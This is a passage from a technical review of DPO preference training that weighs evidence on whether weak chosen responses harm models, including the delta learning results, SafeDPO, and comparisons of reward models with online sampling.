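DPO on pairs ranked by helpfulness made the model less safe than it was before training, and removing the pairs with unsafe chosen responses reversed the damage. Judged by safety, this is an example of the strong form of the claim. But Kim and colleagues removed two kinds of pairs. In some, an unsafe response beat another unsafe one, as in the critics' argument. In others, an unsafe response beat a safe one because it was more helpful, so the label was wrong about safety. The experiment does not show how much harm each kind did.

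Training on pairs of unsafe responses does not seem very harmful in itself. The model that learned from the safety order became much safer even though its data still included these pairs, with the less harmful response as the chosen one. Kim and colleagues also tried adding an extra margin to the loss for pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, as SafeDPO does. With this margin, DPO with the safety order produced 93.9% harmless responses according to a second harmfulness model, against 97.2% for SafeDPO. Keeping the pairs of unsafe responses can therefore have lowered the harmless rate by only a few points, and perhaps less, since the two methods also order pairs of safe responses differently. Cherednichenko and Klypa likewise found that plain DPO and SafeDPO were both among the safest methods they tested.

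SafeDPO discards such pairs because an unsafe response should never appear. Kim and colleagues give every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity, so the optimal model assigns both responses a probability of zero and their ranking is irrelevant. The experiments suggest that the ranking can still help a model that is not yet close to optimal, because the model learns from it what makes a response safer.

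A cleaner test would train a model only on pairs of unsafe responses, ranked by safety. The nearest equivalent is Razin and colleagues' experiment on pairs in which neither response was a refusal. That training made models refuse less often, but a general reward model picked the chosen responses. Training may therefore improve or worsen a model depending on whether the pairs are ranked by the standard researchers later use to judge it.

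### When DPO approximates imitation

Pan and colleagues' Theorem 4.5 describes a setting in which DPO comes close to imitating chosen responses. The chosen responses come from a fixed source, such as human writers or a stronger model, and the model in training generates a new rejected response at each step.

Because every pair starts with a gradient weight of 1/2, *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) splits the first DPO step into two parts, an average push towards the chosen responses and an average push away from the rejected ones. When the model itself generates the rejected responses, the average push away from them is zero:

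Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

If a model has two possible responses with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, slightly raising the first response's logit raises its log probability at a rate of 0.3 and lowers the other's at a rate of 0.7. Weighted by how often the model generates each response, these effects cancel, since 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Only the gradient term that raises the log probability of the chosen responses remains, and this is the SFT gradient.

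Later in training the weights differ from 1/2. Pan and colleagues approximate the sigmoid by σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4, which is accurate while implicit rewards are close together. The extra term adds a penalty for leaving the reference model, and for small β the result is

gradient of DPO loss ≈ (β/2) · ∇[ SFT loss + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ].

With β = 0.1, the penalty's coefficient is only 0.05, so the model mostly imitates. The theorem holds even if the chosen response is no better than the one the model has just generated. If the fixed responses are poor, DPO in this setting should pull a good model towards them, much as SFT would, and all of the strong form would then hold.

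Pan and colleagues tested the theorem only with the best tier. On UltraFeedback, this form of online DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, and SFT on the same chosen responses reached 35.8%. On Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. The two methods scored within a point of each other on each of the other four benchmarks. The theorem predicts such similar scores, but they do not prove that the two methods changed the model in the same way.

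The equivalence depends on the rejected responses being fresh, ordinary samples from the model. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), a safer model wrote the chosen responses and the original model wrote the rejected ones, which stayed fixed during training. SFT alone gave fluent text but only limited gains in safety, while DPO alone made the model safer but its text worse. Xiao and colleagues' pairs of two excellent responses also break the condition, because the rejected responses were far from ordinary samples. The push away from them probably cancelled much of the push towards the chosen responses, whereas SFT on the same chosen responses would have had no opposing push.

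### Better data and missing scores

SFT also improves with better examples, so the results from Pan and colleagues' tiers don't show that DPO suffers because it ignores scores. SFT on the best tier nearly matched ordinary DPO on pairs of best and worst responses, with win rates of 35.8% and 36.5% on UltraFeedback. The SFT loss, −log π(y), also has no term for quality, and a model that imitates poor examples will usually write worse responses than one that imitates good ones. Most ways of learning from examples produce a better model when the examples are better, so this effect does not single out a flaw in direct alignment.

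The tier experiments varied only the data, so they don't isolate the effect of ignoring the scores. Measuring that would require comparing methods on the same data. Suppose DPO reaches a win rate of 26% on a dataset with many poor chosen responses. If a method that uses the scores also reaches 26% on those pairs, ignoring the scores did not lower DPO's win rate, even if both methods would do much better with good responses. If the other method reaches 33%, ignoring the scores lowered the win rate by 7 points.

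Pan and colleagues' datasets would not be ideal for this comparison, because each has only one chosen response per prompt, and all the chosen responses in a dataset come from the same tier. When that tier is low, a method that used the scores could give the chosen responses less weight, but it would have no better responses to learn from.

Kim and colleagues' experiment comes closer, since SafeDPO uses absolute safety labels on the same responses that DPO learned from. The share of harmless responses was 60 percentage points higher with SafeDPO than with DPO trained on pairs ordered by helpfulness. But 37 of those points came from ordering the pairs by safety, which DPO can do without absolute labels. Knowing which responses were unsafe in absolute terms accounts for at most the other 23.

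## Whether a model can improve on chosen responses worse than its own

Pan and colleagues' model improved even when trained on the lowest tier of chosen responses, but those responses may still have been better than the model's own. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took their chosen responses from models weaker than the one they were training. Their results are the best evidence against the strong form of the claim.

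They write μ(x, y) for the utility of response y to prompt x, by whatever standard a developer cares about. The "delta" is the gap in utility between the two responses in a pair. Their hypothesis is that there exist natural preference pairs, with the chosen response better than the rejected one, that meet two conditions for a given model M:

1. The chosen response's utility is no higher than M's current capability, so SFT on it hurts M or at best does not help.
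2. Preference training on the pair improves M beyond the chosen response's utility.

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist. Confirming it would show that reinforcing poor chosen responses doesn't always make a model worse, but some could still do harm.

### Weak responses preferred to weaker ones

Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena. The highest-rated model left in the data, Vicuna-33B, had a rating of 1091, below Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at 1103 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 1176. The highest-scoring remaining response to each prompt became the chosen one. They then trained both Llama models on this dataset, UltraFeedback-Weak, using either DPO on the pairs or SFT on the chosen responses alone. The averages below cover eight benchmarks.

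| Training | 3B model, average | 8B model, average | 8B model, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B model, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 | 24.9 | 78.2 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 | 8.9 | 59.9 |
| DPO on pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 | 26.3 | 81.1 |

Training the 8B model to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average score by 7.8 points, whereas DPO on the same responses raised it by 0.6. The gain is small, and the model got slightly worse at coding and at one reasoning test. But the strong form of the claim predicts a loss, and the average score did not fall.

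Some chosen responses may still have been better than Llama's own, since the ratings apply to whole models. A further experiment rules this out by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write the chosen responses itself. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the rejected ones, for the same 50,000 prompts. DPO raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, but lowered it to 63.2 when the labels were reversed. It therefore mattered which model's responses were labelled as chosen, although the differences are small and reported without error bars.

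SFT on the model's own responses also lowered its average, to 62.7. A drop after SFT therefore does not prove that the training responses were worse than the model's own, though a drop of 7.8 points is hard to explain any other way.

The gradient suggests that most of the early learning came from pushing the model away from the smaller model's responses. The chosen responses were the model's own, and the gradient from responses that a model samples from itself averages to zero at the start of training, as the comparison between online DPO and imitation showed for rejected responses. This is only approximate here, because Geng and colleagues took the most probable token at each step instead of sampling. But it explains how a model can surpass its chosen responses, since the rejected ones also provide information.

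### Three bold sections preferred to two

In one experiment, Geng and colleagues defined utility as the number of sections with bold headings. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for responses with a specified number of these sections, built 16,384 training examples from the responses, and trained the same model on them. They then counted the sections in its responses to new prompts.

| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Sections written afterwards |
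|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

A simplified model shows why SFT and DPO moved in opposite directions on the same three-section responses. Suppose that the number of sections k follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with a mean of 5.9. Training can change only one weight, w, which multiplies the probability of k sections by exp(w·k) before normalising. The mean then becomes 5.9 · exp(w). SFT on three-section responses has a best value of w, which brings the mean down to 3. The DPO loss for preferring three sections to two is

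−log σ( β · w · (3 − 2) ) = −log σ(β · w),

which keeps falling as w grows. A weight of 2.6 already brings the mean to about 79. Preferring nine sections to eight would give exactly the same loss, so the level of the chosen response has no influence on the result. The simplified model does not explain everything, since SFT on nine-section responses also overshot.

This result gives some support to both sides of the dispute over poor chosen responses. If DPO reinforced chosen responses in the way critics describe, the model's output should have fallen towards three sections. Instead, the number of sections rose, and the two control runs show that the order of the responses caused the change. The model improved greatly by the experiment's own measure of utility.

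Training on these pairs ruined the model by any ordinary measure. In one example from Geng and colleagues, the number of sections rose from 5 to 89, and nearly every word became a heading. Someone who prefers three sections to two does not want eighty, but nothing in the pairs indicates where to stop. Critics describe a model that settles on the chosen response, whereas this one went far past it. Adding judge scores would not have prevented this, because no response in the pairs had more than three sections, so no score could have shown that eighty is too many.

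The training settings may have contributed. Geng and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each response's log ratio by its length in tokens, with β set to 5 or 10. For a 500-token response, β = 5 amounts to multiplying the log ratio by 0.01, a tenth of the usual 0.1, so the model has to move further from the reference model to reduce the loss by the same amount.

### A full training recipe without strong models

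Geng and colleagues next tested the idea at a realistic scale. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, builds its preference pairs from about 271,000 prompts, with responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and ratings from GPT-4o. They kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one, so the labels depended only on which model was larger. This saved about $10,000 in GPT-4o ratings and cut the computation for generating responses to about 6% of the original. GPT-4o rated Tülu 3's chosen responses 4.44 out of 5 on average and the 3B model's 3.98.

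| Benchmark | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Qwen 2.5 3B | After DPO on Qwen pairs | After DPO on Tülu 3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| PopQA (recalling facts) | 29.6 | 15.7 | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| DROP (reasoning about a text) | 61.2 | 31.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| Average of all eleven | 57.2 | 57.5 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

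The two datasets worked about equally well on average. The Qwen pairs led by 0.4 points, but that means little because Geng and colleagues reported the best of five random seeds, following the practice of Tülu 3's developers.

Qwen 2.5 3B had about the same average score as the model being trained, but its strengths were different. It was twice as accurate on MATH, so the improvement there could be ordinary learning from a better teacher. IFEval is a fairer test, because Qwen 2.5 3B scored 7 points lower than the model being trained, which still gained 7 points. In another run, Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 0.5B wrote the rejected ones. The 1.5B model's average was 11.4 points below Tülu-3-8B-SFT's, but training on these pairs still raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average by 2.1 points.

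The results held for another starting model and another training method. Training on pairs from the same two Qwen models raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, while training on its original preference data gave 54.8. Using SimPO instead of DPO raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT to 62.4. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave 62.9.

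Safety got worse on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs and to 79.1 after training on the Tülu 3 pairs. Geng and colleagues note that Qwen 2.5 3B was easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so on this measure the chosen responses came from the worse model. This cannot fully explain the drop, because Llama 3.2 3B resisted jailbreaks better than Llama 3.2 1B, and training on its responses over the 1B model's still lowered the average to 82.0. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which both recipes share, are responsible.

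### How weak the chosen responses can be

To find out when the gains stop, Geng and colleagues used seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They paired each model with every smaller one to make 21 datasets. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the gap between two models was the difference between their average ratings.

Training on a wider gap gave a better model up to about 0.55 points, after which results levelled off. Gains also grew with the strength of the model that wrote the chosen responses, but hardly grew further once it matched the model being trained. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the one being trained. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model gave larger gains than SFT on responses from the 72B model.

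Geng and colleagues conclude that the chosen response has to meet only a low threshold, which they describe as not being significantly worse than the starting model. But they did not find a quality level below which gains stop. Only the 1.5B model was much weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and its responses could be paired only with those of the 0.5B model, so the quality of the chosen responses could not vary separately from the gap between chosen and rejected. Training on that dataset gave a smaller improvement than the gap would predict, which suggests that very weak chosen responses reduce the benefit, but this is a single data point.

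Only two of the 21 datasets made the model worse, and they had the best chosen responses. Critics who worry about poor chosen responses would not have predicted this. In both datasets, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. Chosen and rejected responses both became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both responses are much better than the model's own, lowering their probability suppresses good behaviour.

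### Why the difference between two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also prove that learning from two weak teachers can work in logistic regression, a simple classification method. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and its correct label depends on which side of a plane it lies on. The true plane has direction θ*, and a model is a guess θ at that direction. If α is the cosine of the angle between θ and θ*, the model's error rate is arccos(α)/π, so a model that is right 80% of the time has α = 0.81.

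Two teachers label every input. The student learns to prefer the label from the better teacher, θ_w, to the label from the worse one, θ_l. Where the teachers agree, the two terms of the loss cancel and the student learns nothing. Where they disagree, it moves towards the better teacher's label. Averaged over all inputs, with each teacher's direction scaled to length 1, the student moves in the direction

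v = θ_w − θ_l.

The component of v along the true direction is α_w − α_l, which is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however bad both are. The rest of v comes from the teachers' mistakes. Write α_0 for the student's own cosine and N for the overlap between those mistakes and the student's existing ones. Training then improves the student if

(α_w − α_l)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 · N.

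In high dimensions, unrelated mistakes are nearly orthogonal, so N is close to zero and most pairs of teachers satisfy the condition. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs satisfy it once the dimension d exceeds 2,000.

The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If the mistakes of the student and both teachers are mutually orthogonal, the best accuracy the student can reach by moving along v is 80.2%. Moving much further makes it worse than when it started, and in the limit its accuracy falls to 57%. If the two teachers' mistakes point in the same direction, most of them cancel in θ_w − θ_l, and the student can reach 87%. This may be one reason pairs of models from the same family work well, since they probably share many mistakes.

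The proof uses a simpler loss than DPO's, without a reference model or sigmoid weight. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a language model in a similar way, without the weight, it ended up repeating one word. The proof shows how two poor teachers can be useful, but it does not guarantee that a language model will benefit.

### Learning from wrong answers

Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) explored a similar idea earlier in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, training Llama-3-8B only on pairs of wrong answers. If the shortest path through a network has length 5, for example, an answer of 8 is less wrong than 11. The four tasks were shortest paths, knowledge puzzles, commonsense questions and short biographies. For most runs, GPT-4o judged which answer was less wrong without seeing the correct answer.

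Averaged over tasks and settings, accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points, and the remaining wrong answers became less wrong. On shortest paths, pairs of the model's own wrong answers raised accuracy from 14.2% to 29.2%, while pairs of right and wrong answers raised it only to 15.3%. On the knowledge puzzles, right answers helped far more, raising accuracy from 55.5% to 80.5%, compared with at most 62.7% for pairs of wrong answers. Each test set had only about 60 questions or fewer, so the results for single tasks are rough.

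All of these chosen responses were wrong, and therefore poor on a fixed scale, but training on them still made the model answer correctly more often. Better chosen responses usually helped more, which fits the milder meaning of premise 4.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Decomposing the Delta*, which studied models that write out long chains of reasoning. One pass of SFT on responses from s1-7B, a fairly weak reasoning model, made Nemotron-8B worse at mathematics. DPO with s1-7B's responses as chosen and those of the smaller s1-3B as rejected made it better. It improved about as much as it did with DPO on pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, in which responses checked to be correct were chosen over incorrect ones.

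A second experiment by Lee and colleagues complicates the explanation. They built four datasets from the same 3,500 problems, one for each combination of right and wrong answers as the chosen and rejected responses. Nemotron-8B's accuracy in mathematics rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% after training on right answers preferred to wrong ones, and to 71.9% with wrong answers preferred to other wrong answers. But it also rose when wrong answers were preferred to right ones. Lee and colleagues infer that the model learned more from the quality of the reasoning than from the final answer. Some of the gain may instead come from DPO training itself, regardless of which response is preferred. A control with reversed labels, like the one Geng and colleagues used with Llama's own responses, is therefore needed to interpret small gains from wrong-over-wrong pairs.

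### Later use, and the problem of style

Developers have since adopted the method, though usually with strong chosen responses. *Olmo 3*, for example, pairs chosen responses from Qwen3-32B with rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. DPO on these pairs raised its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 69.1% to 78.6% and its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 75.8 to 81.9, but lowered its IFEval score from 83.9 to 80.6. Qwen3-32B scored 75.6%, 90.2 and 86.5 on these tests, better than the model before DPO on all three. The results therefore show that a wide gap in quality between the paired responses is useful, but they don't show that weak chosen responses are enough.

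The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes running DPO with Olmo 3's reasoning pairs on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. At first, the model was less accurate after DPO than after SFT. The same recipe did not harm an ordinary model, and the problem went away when the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the sub-networks. So a model can get worse during DPO for reasons unrelated to the chosen responses.

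Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) pose the most serious challenge to the method in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took the preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT, which contain responses from many models ranked by a language-model judge, and replaced all the responses with ones from a single pair of models. The original data raised the model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by an average of 0.14 points across several pairs. Six other models also did worse with responses from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B than with the original data.

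Curci and colleagues blame differences in style. Suppose the model that writes the chosen responses uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share p_w of its responses, and the model that writes the rejected ones uses it in a share p_l. Someone who looks only at that feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy

1/2 + |p_w − p_l| / 2.

With shares of 90% and 30%, the accuracy is 80%. More data from the same two models would not lower it, so DPO can reduce its loss by teaching the model to use bullet points. With many models in the pool, the one that uses bullet points most is not always the winner, so bullet points predict the winner less accurately. Adding more models to the pool, even without a judge, recovered part of the lost performance for most of the models tested.

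The bold-sections experiment is an extreme case of this problem, because one stylistic feature predicted the label every time. Again, the quality of the chosen responses was not the cause. Curci and colleagues find that the larger model in each pair did write better responses, but the model trained on those pairs learned the wrong distinction from the ranking.

Their results are hard to reconcile with OLMo-2-7B-SFT's 5-point gain from a single pair of Qwen models. The starting models differ in size, most of the pairs came from different models, and Geng and colleagues tuned more settings, including the amount of data. No experiment has shown which of these differences matters.

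### Does the quality of chosen responses matter or not?

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of chosen responses is the main influence on DPO's performance, while Geng and colleagues conclude that weak chosen responses work nearly as well as strong ones. Both teams started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the starting model cannot explain the disagreement.

Pan and colleagues call it "intuitively unreasonable" to expect a model to write much better responses than the chosen ones. They base this on the special case of their formula where β = 1 and the reference model writes the rejected responses. When a weaker model writes the rejected responses, the same formula predicts an improvement. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, and the model that writes the chosen responses does so 70% of the time.

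| Source of rejected responses | Correct rejected responses | Correct after DPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The reference model | 80% | 70% |
| A weaker model | 60% | 86% |

In the second row, correct answers are 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 times as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones, and wrong answers are 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 times as common. DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of 4:1 by 1.17/0.75, which gives 6.2:1. The formula assumes that the two responses are independent, which is true here because the label depends only on which model wrote the response. With β = 0.1 the formula gives 99.7% correct answers, far more than any real experiment has achieved, so it predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

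The choice of benchmark accounts for another part. Pan and colleagues found their largest effects on AlpacaEval 2, where moving from the low to the best chosen tier on UltraFeedback added 10.7 points. AlpacaEval 2 is only one of the eleven benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' average, so the same improvement would raise that average by about 1 point. On Pan and colleagues' other four benchmarks, the average was 65.0 before training and 68.3, 68.6, 70.4 and 71.2 after training on the low, medium, high and best tiers. More than half of the total gain came with the low tier, and moving from high to best added less than a point. This looks much more like the levelling off that Geng and colleagues report.

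Pan and colleagues controlled the gap better, holding it nearly constant while they changed the level. Geng and colleagues took the most successful dataset for each model that wrote chosen responses, whatever its gap. They also tuned the learning rate and β separately for each dataset, while Pan and colleagues used one setting throughout. Separate tuning may have made good and poor datasets look more alike.

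The two teams also measured quality on different scales. Geng and colleagues compared whole models by their benchmark scores, which shows roughly where the model in training stood. Pan and colleagues scored individual responses with a reward model. For their on-policy data, they also scored samples from the starting model but don't report the average, so their low tier could lie on either side of the threshold.

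Xiao and colleagues sampled every response in their experiment from the model being trained, so the chosen responses can be compared with the model's own average. Chosen responses well below that average still improved the model, as Geng and colleagues would expect. But with the gap between chosen and rejected responses held constant, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising as the chosen responses went from average to far above average, as Pan and colleagues would expect.

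There is still no explanation for why weak chosen responses lowered IFEval accuracy in one study and raised it in another. When Pan and colleagues trained on low-tier chosen responses from Open Assistant 2, accuracy fell by nearly 8 points. Geng and colleagues trained the same starting model on their weakest chosen responses, which came from a model that scored only 44.2 on IFEval, and its score rose from 71.3 to 72.5.

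## Whether training with a reward model avoids the problem

Premise 5 is that training with an explicit reward model prevents the harm that poor chosen responses might do. In the earlier small examples, DPO and RLHF produced the same model from the same pairs, so the premise is true only if RLHF has some advantage that was absent from those examples.

If training with a reward model has an advantage over DPO, the model's numerical scores are unlikely to be the reason. The reward model learns them from the same pairs as DPO, so they contain no extra information about how good a response is in absolute terms. A reward model trained on actual ratings would have that information, but only because of the ratings. It is more plausible that a reward model judges unfamiliar responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward does, or that reinforcement learning helps by scoring responses the language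 model generates during training, whereas DPO usually learns from a fixed set.

### DPO and PPO on mixed-quality pairs

Morimura and colleagues compared the two methods directly while varying the quality of the data. They applied SFT to a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, then had it answer prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions. In place of human judges, they used a larger public reward model, which they call the gold reward model, to label the response pairs and later score the trained models.

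| Dataset | Chosen response | Average chosen score | Average rejected score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | Better of 2 samples | −2.15 | −3.18 | 1.03 |
| High quality | Best of 16 samples | −0.95 | −2.79 | 1.84 |
| Mixed | Half from each dataset | −1.55 | −2.98 | 1.43 |

They ran DPO and PPO on the high-quality and mixed datasets, five times each. PPO used a reward model with 70 million parameters, trained on the same pairs. DPO's models scored lower after training on the mixed data than on the high-quality data, while PPO's scored about the same after training on either. This is the best direct evidence for premise 5. However, PPO's scores were only comparable to DPO's overall, so its advantage was a smaller drop when the data got worse.

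The result concerns the milder meaning of premise 4, in which poorer chosen responses produce a smaller improvement, because the experiment does not test chosen responses that are worse than the model's own. Both responses in each low-quality pair were ordinary samples from the model, so their overall average score of −2.67 estimates the quality of what the model normally wrote. The chosen responses in these pairs averaged half a point higher.

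The gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank as the quality of the chosen ones fell, so PPO may have coped better with closer pairs rather than with poorer chosen responses. The models were also tiny, their responses were at most 64 tokens long, and the same gold reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores. Unlike DPO, PPO used a separate reward model and sampled new responses during training, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences made it more robust.

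### Dropping pairs that the model has outgrown

Morimura and colleagues then tried to give DPO some of the same protection with their filter. At the start of each pass through the data, the model being trained generates one new response for each pair, and a reward model trained on the preference pairs scores both that response and the chosen one. If the new response scores higher, the filter permanently removes the pair.

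The filter's standard rises as the model improves. The filter will usually keep a chosen response that scores 4 while the model writes responses that score 3, and will usually remove it once the model writes responses that score 5. The outcome also depends on chance, because the filter uses a single sample. If a chosen response is better than 80% of what the model writes, the pair has a 20% chance of removal on each pass and a 67% chance of removal within five passes, even with a perfect reward model.

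With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, filtered DPO on the mixed data performed about as well as ordinary DPO on the high-quality data. The results were generally worse with a safety margin, which made the filter remove a pair only if the new response was clearly better.

A more realistic test used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A quarter of the responses came from the original datasets, and the SFT model generated the rest. GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with the SFT model's.

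| Dataset | DPO, win rate | Filtered DPO, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Harmlessness | 89.1% | 94.4% |

Two human annotators also compared the two trained models on 50 prompts from each dataset. They preferred the filtered model in 66% of their judgements on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness. These results show that the filter improves DPO, but not how RLHF would have done, because there was no PPO run on these dialogues.

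The filter used no extra quality judgements, because its reward model learned from the same pairs as DPO. But it also compared the chosen response with what the language model would otherwise write, which the pairs do not do. Whether a response should become more probable depends on that comparison, as the RLHF solution showed earlier.

### The same pairs with and without a reward model

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference between the methods in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, where they held nearly everything else constant. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using one set of human preference pairs. In the offline version, they trained the model on those pairs with DPO. In the online version, they trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it to rank 25 summaries of each post written by the language model. The highest- and lowest-ranked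 summaries became a new pair for DPO. Both versions started from the same SFT model and used the same loss and settings.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the difference stayed roughly constant as the amount of preference data changed. An online round also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

This result is surprising because the reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the pairs it learned from. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the training data by generating pairs for additional prompts hardly improved the results, so the benefit does not seem to come from having more examples. They favour the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. If so, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from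 limited data, and the second stage only has to find a language model that scores well under that rule.

Two further experiments fit this explanation. When the task was to write a two-word summary, which is hardly more complicated than judging one, the online version's lead shrank to about one percentage point. The lead disappeared when quality was measured by word overlap with a human-written summary. To judge by that measure, a reward model would have to learn the reference summaries, and a model that had learned them could write them out.

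These experiments hold the pairs fixed, as a fair test of RLHF should, but they do not vary the quality of the chosen responses. They show that a reward model and fresh samples can produce better results from the same preferences. This advantage might be just as large if all the chosen responses were excellent, in which case it would have little to do with the critics' complaint.

### How well each kind of reward generalises

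A reward model can protect against poor chosen responses only if it scores good responses correctly even when they appear in no pair. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit reward models with the implicit rewards that DPO learns. In each comparison, the pairs, loss and starting model were the same, and only the calculation of the reward differed.

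An explicit reward model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, h(y), which represents much of their meaning, and calculates the score from that list. If training changes only this last calculation, one step on a preference pair changes the score of any other response y in proportion to

h(y) · ( h(y_w) − h(y_l) ).

The score rises if y resembles the chosen response more than the rejected one, even if y shares no words with either. The implicit reward also depends on which exact tokens the responses share, so raising it for one response can lower it for a paraphrase.

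Razin and colleagues showed this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which were always chosen, and four that disagreed. After training, both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit reward models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

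The difference was smaller on realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and measured how often each kind of reward ranked new pairs of responses correctly.

| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

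The explicit reward models were better on responses like those in the training data and worse in new subject areas. So RLHF may have an advantage on prompts that a preference dataset covers well, but the results give no reason to expect one everywhere.

In the earlier example with a good response missing from the data, a reward model that generalises by meaning could protect that response if it resembled the poor chosen response more than the even worse rejected one. If it were more like the rejected response, its score would fall. The accuracy figures do not show how often each case occurs, because Razin and colleagues did not sort the test pairs by the quality of the chosen response.

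Razin and colleagues also report a result that complicates Swamy and colleagues' explanation. They trained both kinds of reward to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward was right on 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the explicit one, although its language model could not produce a single correct route. DPO can therefore train a model to recognise correct responses that it cannot write. Razin and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of writing correct responses does not explain why implicit rewards are less accurate, though it may still explain why DPO-trained models are worse.

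*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why an explicit reward may be easier to learn. A reward model gives one score to a finished response, while a language model has to encode the same information in the probability of each successive word, which in effect means estimating how good the likely continuations are. The language model's target therefore depends on the reference model's behaviour as well as the reward, and is more complicated even if the reward is simple.

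They prove this for an artificial task with two-word responses, where each word has d features and only k of them affect the reward. With n preference pairs, the error of the best reward-model estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to k · log(d)/n, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to d/n. With 1,000 features, 10 of which matter, these are 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. Achieving the better rate requires a method that looks for a small number of relevant features, which ordinary reward-model training does not do. But in experiments with GPT-2 large and 1,000 to 9,000 safety pairs, even ordinary reward models ranked responses more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards did when data were scarce.

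### What fresh samples contribute

Most of RLHF's practical advantage may come from when the responses are generated. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real users' prompts, using the same reward model for every method. In offline DPO, the starting model generated all the responses before training began. In online DPO, the current model generated new responses at every step. In an intermediate version, the model used to generate responses was updated every ten steps. All three versions paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They also trained a model with GRPO, which uses the scores themselves.

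In separate runs on mathematics problems, a program that checked the answers replaced the reward model. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 problems.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, updated every ten steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 58.7% |
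| GRPO | 75.2% | 58.1% |

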